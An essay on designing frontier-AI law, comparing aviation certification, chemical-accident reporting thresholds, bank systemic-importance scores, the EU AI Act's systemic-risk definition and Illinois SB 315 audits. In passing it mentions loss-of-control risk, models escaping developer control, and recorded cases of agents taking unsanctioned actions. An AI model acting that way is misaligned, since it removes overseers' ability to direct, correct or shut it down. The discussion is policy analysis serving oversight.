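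### The FAA as a model for AI law

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed modeling AI regulation on agencies such as the FAA. A qualified third party would test models above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Anthropic's summary, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sets the threshold at 10^25 operations and limits the rules to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending.

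The aviation analogy works well for institutions. A technically competent body can examine a model before release, as the FAA examines an airplane, and can withdraw it later. Amodei would also accept private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he supported an entity like FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokers.

The analogy with aviation is much weaker on the standard that a model has to meet. A manufacturer knows roughly what "extremely improbable" requires before it designs the airplane. Amodei's essay refers to "high standards of safety" and "unacceptable risks", and the company's summary refers to "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". Like the state laws, the draft bill that Anthropic later shared with Congress has no figure for likelihood, judging by Baker Botts' account of it.

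The FAA also certifies an airplane for defined conditions, with a trained crew that follows a manual, whereas customers of a general-purpose model connect it to new tools and use it for purposes that nobody tested. Amodei calls the analogy the best one "at least at the current stage", and thinks stricter rules may become necessary if models come to resemble nuclear materials more closely.

The FAA sets the severity classes and leaves the manufacturer to find the failures that belong in each, whereas Amodei names four risks. In a footnote to the same essay, Amodei draws on experience with Anthropic's own voluntary safety framework to warn that, with a fixed list, unimportant requirements could take up 95 percent of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks are missing from it. A system closer to the FAA's would have evaluators look for any failure in the top severity class, and could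 still let the government block a model only for the four named risks.

### Counting the damage from industrial accidents

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) governs sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. It usually goes by the name Seveso III, after the Italian town where a chemical plant released a toxic cloud in 1976. The European Union defines a major accident loosely, as an event such as a fire or explosion that leads to "serious danger to human health or the environment". To decide which accidents national governments must report to the European Commission, however, the European Union relies mostly on counts. Any one of these is enough:

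- a fire, explosion or accidental discharge involving at least 5 percent of the substance's upper qualifying quantity, a tonnage that the directive sets for each substance
- one death
- six people injured on the site, or one person outside it, who spend at least 24 hours in hospital
- homes outside the site that are unusable because of the damage
- an evacuation or confinement of more than two hours, if the number of people times the number of hours reaches 500
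- a loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone service for more than two hours, if the same calculation reaches 1,000
- property damage of at least €2 million on the site or €500,000 outside it
- damage to a stated area of habitat, such as 10 kilometers of river
- for an accident directly involving a dangerous substance, any effects in another country.

Under the first item, a government has to report an accident even if it harms no one. The upper qualifying quantity for chlorine is 25 tonnes, so the reporting threshold is an accidental discharge of 1.25 tonnes. An AI law could treat the theft of a model's weights, or a model's escape from its developer's control, in the same way. That would avoid the problem with SB 53, which covers these events only after someone is hurt.

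The items that multiply people by hours are also useful because they combine how widely a harm spreads with how long it lasts. Evacuating 200 people for three hours gives 600, which is reportable, but evacuating 100 people for the same time gives 300, which isn't. The same unit could measure an outage that an AI agent causes at a hospital or a power company. The European Union says governments should still report near misses of particular technical interest, even if they fall below all the thresholds.

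These counts are practical because officials apply them after an accident, using hospital records, repair bills and maps. Forecasting the casualties from a chlorine leak would require assumptions about how the tank might fail, which way the wind would blow and how quickly the neighbors would close their windows. Under Seveso III, whether a site must take precautions depends on which substances it holds and how much of each, not on casualty counts. An inspector can check those substances and amounts at any time.

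Harm from AI will be harder to count than harm from chemicals. A chemical plant has a clear boundary and a known operator, while a victim of fraud may never learn that a model wrote the message. Even so, reporting an incident is much less demanding than forecasting one, and the thresholds can be low because crossing one only triggers a report.

### Scoring banks by formula

Banking regulators ask how much damage a particular bank's failure would do. Each year the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up in 2009, lists the banks whose failure could disrupt the world economy. The list is based on scores from a formula by the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors. Banks on the list must hold extra capital to absorb losses. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) notes that the Committee publishes the thirteen indicators used to calculate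 the scores.

The indicators fall into five categories with equal weight. These are size, cross-border activity, connections to other financial institutions, the difficulty of replacing the bank's services, and complexity. For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks. One point is one ten-thousandth of that total. The scores for an invented bank could look like this:

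| Category | Bank's average share of the total | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3.5% | 350 |
| Cross-border activity | 4.2% | 420 |
| Interconnectedness | 3.0% | 300 |
| Difficulty of replacement | 2.3% | 230 |
| Complexity | 3.9% | 390 |
| **Score (average)** | | **338** |

A score of 130 puts a bank in the lowest of five groups, called buckets, each 100 points wide. A score of 338 falls in the third bucket, from 330 to 429, which carries a surcharge of 2 percent of risk-weighted assets (loans and investments, adjusted for how risky they are). A bank with that score and $600 billion in risk-weighted assets needs $12 billion in extra capital.

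The 2026 list has 29 banks. BNP Paribas's surcharge rose from 1.5 to 2 percent, while that of the Japanese bank MUFG fell to 1 percent, according to Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank at 2.5 percent. Regulators try to keep the top bucket, at 3.5 percent, empty to discourage banks from growing into it, according to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

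The formula's main advantage is predictability. The Basel Committee (2025) publishes the totals and each bank's indicators, so a bank can check its own score and estimate how an acquisition would change that score. BNP Paribas has until January 2028 to meet its higher requirement. But the score is relative, so a bank can move up because its competitors have shrunk.

The formula also measures only the consequences of failure and ignores its likelihood, which is the hardest question in aviation. Credit Suisse was in the lowest bucket when it collapsed in March 2023. The score was not meant to predict collapses, and using the same method in an AI law would identify the models whose failure would have the worst consequences, but not which models are likely to fail.

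### Managing the figures

A sharp threshold gives banks a reason to keep their scores just below it. The invented bank would need $3 billion less capital if it reduced its score from 338 to 329. If derivatives account for 450 points on one of the three complexity indicators, cutting them by 30 percent would be enough, ignoring the small effect on the total. Where regulators collect the figures only at year-end, the bank can reduce its derivatives in December and rebuild them in January.

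FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the Committee found banks making large adjustments around year-end, particularly in derivatives, and attributed about half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing. According to Finadium, the Committee has proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end values.

Definitions can also change a score. An EU carve-out treats business between countries in Europe's banking union as domestic, which halves the cross-border activity counted for BNP Paribas (Mok, 2026, *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas’ cross-border G-Sib activity*). The size of the surcharge is a policy choice too. US regulators set their own surcharges for American banks and proposed recalibrating them in 2026 (Forvis Mazars, 2026, *Basel III*). A formula therefore leaves plenty to argue about, but most of the argument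 takes place in public before the regulator applies it to anyone.

### Judging companies case by case

US law treats large financial companies other than banks very differently. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary, can place such a company under Federal Reserve supervision. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) sets out the test in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which allows this if either the company's financial distress or the nature, size, interconnectedness or mix of its activities could threaten US financial stability.

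The Council did use numbers for screening. Under its 2012 guidance, it looked more closely at companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and also crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. It then used judgment to decide which ones to designate. It designated four companies, including the insurer MetLife in December 2014, and MetLife sued.

In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington overturned the designation. The Council had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. In MetLife's case, it instead assumed distress and considered what would follow, without admitting that it had changed its approach. It also had not properly estimated the losses MetLife's failure would cause for other firms, or shown how those losses would damage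 the economy, and it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018, and by the end of that year the Council had released the other three companies.

The Council lost largely because it had given the statutory test a more specific meaning and then departed from it. Collyer did not rule that the test itself was too vague. AI evaluators could face the same argument. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a developer would have a good basis for a challenge if an evaluator promised in its approved plan to estimate the likelihood of an attack and then assumed the attack would happen.

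The Council has changed its interpretation repeatedly since the ruling. In 2019 it committed to addressing risky activities across the industry before designating individual companies, and to designating a company only if the benefits justified the costs, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). It also promised to assess the likelihood of distress. The 2023 guidance dropped all three commitments. On March 25, 2026, the Council proposed rescinding that guidance and largely restoring the 2019 approach, according to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). The vote was unanimous, according to the US Treasury, and FSOC's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) invited comments until May 14. In July the Council was still working on a final version, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Newsroom America's *Financial Stability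 Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions votes on the budget and minutes at the September meeting, but none on the guidance.

Although the wording of the statutory test stayed the same, an insurer trying to work out whether it might be designated would have reached different answers in 2018, 2020 and 2024. A bank, by contrast, could have calculated its Basel score each year. The case for judgment is that dangerous institutions do not always fit a formula. The insurer AIG needed a government rescue in 2008 largely because of credit default swaps, a form of protection against bad debts that few people associated with insurance companies. A formula built around ordinary insurance would probably have missed them.

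### What an AI law could borrow

Severity classes would need the least adaptation, since a drafter can define them without knowing any probabilities. An AI law could have four classes: misbehavior that hurts nobody, harm to individuals, deaths or losses confined to one place, and mass casualties. The class would determine how thoroughly the evaluator tests and whether a second evaluator reviews the result. The evaluator would then spend more time on a possible pandemic than on a possible explosion.

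Published indicators are better suited to deciding which models the law covers. Training compute and revenue are already used for this, but a developer can avoid the compute threshold by stopping training just short of 10^26 operations. A score could add the number of users and the hours that agents work without supervision, averaged over a year so that a temporary dip would barely change the score. Like the Basel score, it would indicate how far a failure could spread. It would be a poor measure of danger, because a model with few users could still help one of them build a weapon.

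The FAA's guidance describes "acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with its regulation, and an AI regulator could publish similar guidance. It might accept an uplift trial with a stated design and number of participants as evidence about biological weapons, while allowing an evaluator to justify another method. Developers would know what evidence was sufficient, and evaluators could still use better tests as they appeared.

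A numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe is not yet feasible, but aviation has a precedent for regulating without one. The FAA could not estimate the probability of the many situations that lead to an emergency evacuation, so it exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability requirements and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. An AI law could similarly require specific safeguards against the theft of model weights or against models helping with pathogens, without requiring anyone to certify a probability.

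Better data would eventually make some numerical limits possible. Developers already log how much people use their models. If a law required them to report hours of agent use alongside incidents, regulators could start to calculate accident rates like those British aviation regulators already had when they wrote the Concorde standard.

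## Listing risks or describing them in general terms: the EU definition of systemic risk

The US state laws list the causes of a catastrophe, so an evaluator can ignore any harm with a different cause. The EU's AI Act instead defines "systemic risk" in general terms, without a casualty figure or a list of causes. The final Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, added a list of four risks that every signatory has to assess and a process for finding others. How the developer interprets the general definition mostly determines whether an outside evaluator looks at a risk that is missing from the list, such as discrimination.

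### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition is one long sentence in Article 3(65) of the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces it in an appendix. The European Commission appointed these independent experts to lead the Code's drafting.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Under Article 3(64), capabilities are high-impact if they "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Most of the dispute over the definition concerns the words "specific to". On a narrow reading, a risk counts only if it comes from capabilities that weaker models lack, while on a wide reading, any risk that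 a leading model poses is enough.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", though the Act gives no figure for "significant". The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Because either is enough, a model that a third of Europe's companies depended on might meet this part of the test through its reach alone. It is hard to think of a serious harm that affects none of the five listed interests.

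Finally, the harm must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer to the businesses that build on its model and to their customers. If a lender, an employer and a hospital all use a model that underrates the same group of people, that flaw harms the group in all three places. The phrase fits a biological attack less well, because one person could get help directly from a chatbot and the harm would then spread by infection rather than through anyone's products. The Code covers biological weapons anyway, and a court would probably read the phrase loosely enough to allow that.

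### A reference point that moves

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) calls the definition of high-impact capabilities "recursive" because it depends on what the best models can do at the time. Suppose only two models can plan a successful attack on a power grid, and two years later thirty can, but the best models can by then do something harder. On the narrow reading, grid attacks stop being a systemic risk during those two years, even though many more people now have access to a model that can plan one.

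Strictly speaking, the definition is relative to the most advanced models, not circular. The Basel score for banks is relative too, but banks can check theirs against published totals. The Act does not say who records the capabilities of the most advanced models or where a developer can look them up. Carey adds that regulators can only approximate a model's capabilities until people start using it.

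A second criticism concerns the word "impact", which the definition uses once for capabilities and once for the market. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarizes a 2025 paper by the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis, who finds that this allows two interpretations of where the risk comes from and how far it must extend. Karathanasis worries that developers will exploit the ambiguity. A developer could concede that a risk is serious but deny that it is "systemic".

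Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, question whether systemic risk should be tied to the most advanced models at all, because manipulation, discrimination and false output can cause widespread disruption whichever model produces them. The term comes from finance, where research looks mainly at how distress spreads between institutions, whereas the AI Act focuses on what a single model can do.

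### Which models the Act covers

Article 51 determines which models are subject to extra duties. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate other models, using criteria such as the types of input and output they handle, their autonomy, and whether they have at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The developer of a model over the threshold can argue that it is an exception. Carey points out that the classification has no grades of systemic risk.

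Article 55 then gives the developer four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers.

To assess systemic risks, the developer has to work out which risks meet the definition in Article 3(65). The Act gives little guidance beyond the five broad interests in that definition and some examples in its preamble. Legislators left the detail to the Code of Practice.

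### The four risks in the Code

The Code calls its four compulsory risks "specified systemic risks". It sets no casualty or damage figure for any of them, and three overlap with the US state definition.

| Specified risk | What the Code covers | Main difference from the US state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain | Includes accidents; the state laws cover expert-level help with weapons |
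| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The state laws refer to a model evading its developer's or user's control |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Includes attacks that people direct |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers | Has no equivalent in the state laws |

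The difference on cyberattacks matters most in practice. Under the Code, an evaluator would test whether the model could help a criminal gang that supervises it throughout an attack. California's definition probably leaves out this case.

The descriptions are still standards rather than rules, because an evaluator has to decide, for example, when a model "significantly" lowers the barriers to making a weapon. But a reader can tell from the list which experts to hire, which isn't clear from Article 3(65).

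### Finding risks that are not on the list

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks. They start with five types of risk, which match the five interests in Article 3(65), and list every risk their model might cause. They must draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, privacy, discrimination, mental health, the environment, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent. They must also consider incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

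The developer then considers the nature of each risk. Three characteristics, taken from the wording of Article 3(65), are essential: the link to high-impact capabilities, the significant effect on the market and the spread across the value chain. Six others support the case for treating a risk as systemic, such as speed, irreversibility and the ability of a few people to cause disproportionate harm. The developer also considers the possible sources of the risk. The Code lists 37, including a model's ability to deceive and its number of users.

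Signatories therefore have to consider discrimination, but they may conclude that it isn't a systemic risk of their model. Two developers could both show that they had followed the process and still disagree about the earlier example of a model that misses a dangerous drug interaction. This is clearly a risk to public health, so it belongs on each developer's first list. One might then drop it because a weaker model would make the same mistake at least as often, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The other might keep it because people trust only a very capable model with questions about their medicines.

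### Turning a risk into something testable

For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen. It gathers outside evidence, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate", or ranges for the probability in percent and the damage in euros. AI has no accident record to calculate from, so most estimates will probably be labels.

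The developer then compares the results with acceptance criteria set in its own safety framework. For the four specified risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached. The developer adds a safety margin to allow for errors, such as tests that missed some of what the model can do. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

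Suppose the risk is harmful manipulation, and the scenario is a foreign government using the model to hold private conversations with a million voters. The developer could set a tier at a shift of five percentage points in voting intention after one conversation. If a randomized trial finds a shift of three points, and the developer adds one point because a skilled propagandist might write better prompts, the total is four and the model stays below the tier. An outside evaluator could repeat the trial, but would find it much harder to show that five points was the right limit or that the effect would last until polling day.

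Samwald and colleagues let each developer choose its tiers but require it to justify the choice. An earlier version, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), would have put tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. The final text on acceptance criteria doesn't mention a common scale, so two companies can test for the same four risks and still set very different thresholds for acceptable risk, as they can under California's SB 53.

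Developers have more freedom with risks outside the list. If measurable tiers don't suit such a risk, they can use other criteria they consider appropriate.

### How the list changed between drafts

The drafters published three drafts before the final Code, and the main changes concerned discrimination and other harms to rights.

| Version | Risks named for assessment | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
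| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories may identify more |
| Second draft, comments due January 2025 | The same, except that automated AI research becomes part of "loss of human oversight" | Signatories must consider others, including privacy and child sexual abuse material |
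| Third draft, March 2025 | Discrimination no longer on the list | An optional list, which includes discrimination and privacy |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The four specified risks | Signatories must consider a list of examples and assess any risk they find to be systemic |

The first draft drew opposing complaints. In *On the EU AI Code of Practice* (2024), Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, and Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, argued for a shorter list. They proposed keeping every named risk except discrimination and removing the open-ended wording about effects on "human agency" and "society as a whole". They would add a new risk only if developers could measure it before release and it was extreme, on the scale of more than $10 billion in damage.

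Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, thought the list focused on the wrong risks. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) described biological and similar weapons as a remote concern and loss of control as speculative. It argued that the list nearly ignored the most likely source of large-scale harm, companies putting immature AI into important services. One of its examples was AI-written code causing an outage like the worldwide one caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024. It also noted that the list's categories matched those in the largest developers' own safety plans, and expected this to give smaller developers and outside groups less influence.

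Part of that objection is weaker now that the UK AI Security Institute has recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action, which make loss of control look much less speculative than it did in 2024. The point about who chose the categories still applies, because a list that companies find easy to accept may leave out the harms they would rather not measure.

The second draft gave reasons for the choice of risks. Besides the wording of Article 3(65), the drafters considered whether major international reports recognized a risk, whether a developer could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to do so. The draft still listed large-scale illegal discrimination.

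In the third draft it became optional. Signatories had to consider reasonably foreseeable optional risks, but would select one for further assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities, according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) by CDT, a digital rights group. The drafters said that other EU rules dealt with these risks better, including the data protection rules and the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems (products for sensitive uses such as hiring or education).

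### The objections of March 2025

Eight of the AI Act's negotiators then wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the Act. Five were sitting members of the European Parliament, two were former members, and one was Carme Artigas, who had represented the national governments in the talks. They protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", which they said Parliament and the governments had never intended.

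Their legal argument was that the drafters had confused the test for which models the Act covers with the test for which risks developers must assess. In their view, high-impact capabilities help determine which models are covered, but the developer of a covered model must assess the risks to all five interests, whether or not a weaker model would also pose them. They also argued that a code of practice cannot narrow legislation.

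The text of the Act partly supports each side. In Article 3(65), the words "specific to" describe the risk, not the model, which supports the drafters. But Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, lists harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and damage to privacy among its examples of systemic risks. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the question will stay open unless a court decides it.

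The open letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) made a similar complaint and also objected to the treatment of child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The second draft had required signatories only to consider those two risks, so the third draft downgraded discrimination more than either of them.

CDT challenged the drafters by citing research on prejudice against speakers of African American English, which found that larger models can understand the dialect better and yet be more prejudiced against it. If that pattern is general, some discrimination grows with capability and belongs on the list even under the drafters' own narrow reading.

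CDT also doubted that other laws would fill the gap. The rules for high-risk systems apply to the company that builds a product, and that company usually cannot redesign the model inside it. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess systemic risks applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The final Code partly met these objections. When signatories look for risks, they must now draw on the list of examples, which includes discrimination, privacy and both kinds of sexual imagery. But they can still reject any of these risks by finding that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

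### Guidance and enforcement up to late 2026

The Code is voluntary, but Articles 3(65) and 55 also bind developers that have not signed it. The AI Office therefore suggested, in a note to the second draft, that the list might belong in official guidelines, which would apply the same interpretation to all developers.

The drafters wanted the Commission to adopt the narrow reading. In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, they asked it to say that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and feared that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. Around twenty-five had passed it by 2025, according to Carey. If the Commission agreed, a company whose model had passed the threshold but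 was well behind the leading models might have very little to assess.

The European Commission's web page on the Code describes systemic risks as "risks from the most advanced models". This wording gives some support to the drafters' view, but it could also describe every risk that such a model poses, and a web page has no legal force.

The duties are taking effect in stages. Under the timetable in the 2024 Act, the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. As of December 2026, some older models are still in their grace period.

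A separate delay weakens the argument that other rules would address discrimination. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, a developer can decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk while the companies using its model have no high-risk duties to meet. The paper also finds that the Act does too little about the fairness of decisions that AI agents make, even where it applies.

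### The case for a closed list

Ball and Brundage argue that developers and evaluators can test for the risks on a closed list before release, which is the best argument for having one. An evaluator can give a model a hacking exercise and score the result, but no comparable exercise measures the model's effect on "society as a whole", which would show only after years of use. If such effects count as systemic risks, a developer has to treat an unreleased model as dangerous without being able to find out whether it is.

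A closed list also makes reports comparable. If five developers must assess cyber offence, the AI Office can compare the five chapters to see which company used the weakest tests. With an open description, one company might report twelve risks and another four, and the reader could not tell whether the second company has a safer model or did a less careful search.

A list also limits the discretion of both developers and evaluators. A developer cannot decide that loss of control does not apply to it, and an evaluator cannot add a new subject halfway through an engagement.

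However, measurability is a less reliable guide than it seems. Ball and Brundage included persuasion among the risks that developers can measure before release, but Hugging Face said persuasion depends too much on context to evaluate in the model alone. Both have a point, because a trial can measure the effect of one conversation but not the effect on an election. Biological weapons are on every list, even though no test can show how many people an attack would kill.

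Carey warns that leaving developers to fill in the definition will push it toward risks they can model and quantify, citing the demotion of fundamental rights as an example. The second draft's criteria support this, because the drafters openly favored risks that someone already knew how to assess. That preference is sensible for choosing what to test this year but a poor way to decide which risks matter, because nobody develops tests for a risk that no law covers and no customer asks about.

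Ball and Brundage also want evaluators to measure only the danger a model adds to what is already available. This keeps attention on new abilities, but it has the same weakness as the moving reference point in Article 3(64). If ten companies release equally capable models one after another, the last nine add almost no danger by this measure, even though there are nine more sets of safeguards that could fail.

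### The case for an open description

A list of risks can include only the dangers its writers have thought of. Hacker and colleagues give a recent example of harm outside the four specified risks. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale. The Code mentions such images among its examples, but much weaker image generators can make them too, so a developer could argue that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities. The harm became so widespread because Grok was connected to a social network.

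Some failures also involve several models at once. Hacker and colleagues describe institutions that make the same mistake at the same time because their models have similar training data, as when trading programs all sell together. An evaluator who works through a fixed list for one model could easily miss this. The Code's open process is more likely to find it because the Code lists interactions with other AI models among the sources of risk.

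Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act treats systemic risk as a technical property of models and overlooks the institutions that use them. This criticism is justified for Article 3(65) but less so for the Code, which directs developers to consider the number of users, the degree of human oversight and the tools a model can reach. But a developer often knows little about how a bank or hospital has set up the model.

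The argument about incentives seems the most important one for independent evaluation. CDT said that the third draft encouraged companies to avoid looking at optional risks, because selecting a risk created work and ignoring it carried no penalty. It added that outside assessors had to examine only the risks the developer had identified and did not have to look for omissions. The final Code still ties outside evaluators' tests to each identified systemic risk, so a developer that drops discrimination from its list also removes it from the evaluator's mandate.

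An open description doesn't solve this problem if the developer interprets it. The Code requires developers to report to the AI Office how they identified systemic risks and to justify the ones they identified, but it doesn't clearly require a reason for each risk they rejected. A drafter could add that requirement and let the evaluator say whether the reasons are convincing. In the drug interaction case, the developer would have to explain in writing why it thought the danger was not systemic, and a doctor on the evaluator's team could disagree in the published report.

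This would combine the two approaches with a modest amount of extra work. The evaluator would run full tests and reach findings only on the listed risks, where methods exist, and would review the developer's reasoning on the others. A drafter borrowing from the EU definition should also replace "specific to" with wording such as "that the model's capabilities or reach materially increase". This would cover the drug interaction, the sexual images and the grid attack that thirty models can plan, but would still exclude harms to which the model makes no real difference.

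## Choosing the question the evaluator must answer

An evaluator who assesses risk has to decide what counts as a catastrophe, while one who audits a developer's compliance with its own safety framework doesn't. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards if a model raises the share of untrained people who can plan a biological attack by ten percentage points. An uplift trial shows a rise of eight points, and the developer releases the model with its ordinary safeguards. A compliance auditor would check that the developer ran the trial and applied its threshold, and would find nothing wrong. A risk assessor would also ask whether a rise of eight points is already dangerous.

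A law needs to define harm more precisely when the evaluator has to reach a conclusion about harm, and more precisely still when that conclusion can block a release or protect a developer in court. Current laws and proposals differ widely in what they require the evaluator to conclude.

| Text | What the evaluator has to conclude | Must developers use an evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure | Yes, every year from 2028, for large developers |
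| Great American AI Act (federal discussion draft) | Whether the developer complied, and whether its framework is adequate | Yes, twice a year, for large developers |
| EU Code of Practice | How the model performs in tests for each systemic risk the developer has identified | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions |
| Anthropic's framework | How high the risk is in four categories | Yes, regularly |
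| Ohio HB 628 and Minnesota SF 4636 | Whether a model meets a definition that the evaluator wrote | No |
| California SB 813 | What risks the model poses | No |

### Auditing compliance in Illinois

Under SB 315, the auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act. The enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor's report to contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied
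- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority
- a list of the people who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have
- the audit's method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
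- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Catastrophic risk is not on this list. It matters only indirectly, through Section 10, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing it. The framework must explain how the developer sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the auditor checks that the explanation is there and that the developer acted on it. The auditor's mandate does not include judging whether the thresholds are at the right level.

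The auditor may still need to judge danger in one situation. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If the developer in the example announced that its model gave attackers no meaningful help, an auditor could hardly check that statement without deciding whether eight percentage points is meaningful. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15, so the compulsory audit does not directly cover it.

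The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act and other materials it reasonably needs, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips the audit or violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

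In this design, the legislature defines harm, using the same wording as California. The developer decides what that definition means in practice when it chooses its thresholds, and the auditor contributes very little.

### TechNet's objection

At a state senate hearing on May 20, 2026, Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet said that Illinois would be "requiring private actors to make highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards, certification or clear regulatory guardrails. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the Republican leader, John Curran, had said a week earlier that nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbor from being the auditor. Amendments then clarified who could audit and what the audit should include, but did not satisfy TechNet.

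The objection combines complaints about vague wording and missing standards. NetChoice, another trade group, developed the complaint about vague wording most fully. In NetChoice's testimony, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) asked whether a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe would be "unreasonable", or a 0.01 percent chance, and whether "meaningful" human oversight requires a person to review every decision or every tenth one. Bos argued that an auditor cannot certify compliance with undefined words, so the audit would become "theater".

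Most of this criticism does not apply to the law as enacted. The act doesn't ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it has none of the child-safety provisions that Bos also attacked. The phrase "no meaningful human oversight" appears in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the auditor does not have to certify that oversight was meaningful. The phrase would matter only in an unusual audit, such as one of a developer that left cyberattacks out of its framework on the grounds that people would always supervise them.

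The words "substantially" and "material" still require judgment. If a developer promised five tests before release and ran the fifth a week late, two auditors could disagree about whether that was a material deviation. But they could both verify that the test was late and would disagree only about how much that mattered, which is much easier to settle than the probability of a pandemic.

The complaint about missing standards is stronger. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which were written for company accounts. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), a trade association's letter to Governor JB Pritzker, pointed out that AI compliance auditors have no recognized certification, licensing or oversight. CCIA wanted the state to establish first whether qualified auditors existed and what standards they would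 apply. The legislature gave the market until 2028 to produce them, but did not assign any agency to write standards.

Industry was divided on the bill, but OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Some supporters thought the audit required too little. WTOP reported that Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a non-profit that helped shape the bill, said a developer could pass the audit and still release something risky. To catch that problem, an auditor would have to make the kind of judgment that TechNet objected to.

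SB 315 also leaves room for evaluator shopping, in which a developer seeks the most lenient evaluator. For example, a developer could ask three auditors how they would treat a late test and hire the least strict. The act forbids payment that depends on the result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, but a developer can still choose an auditor whose result is easy to predict. It can also make any auditor's job easier by filling its framework with phrases such as "where appropriate", which leave less to violate.

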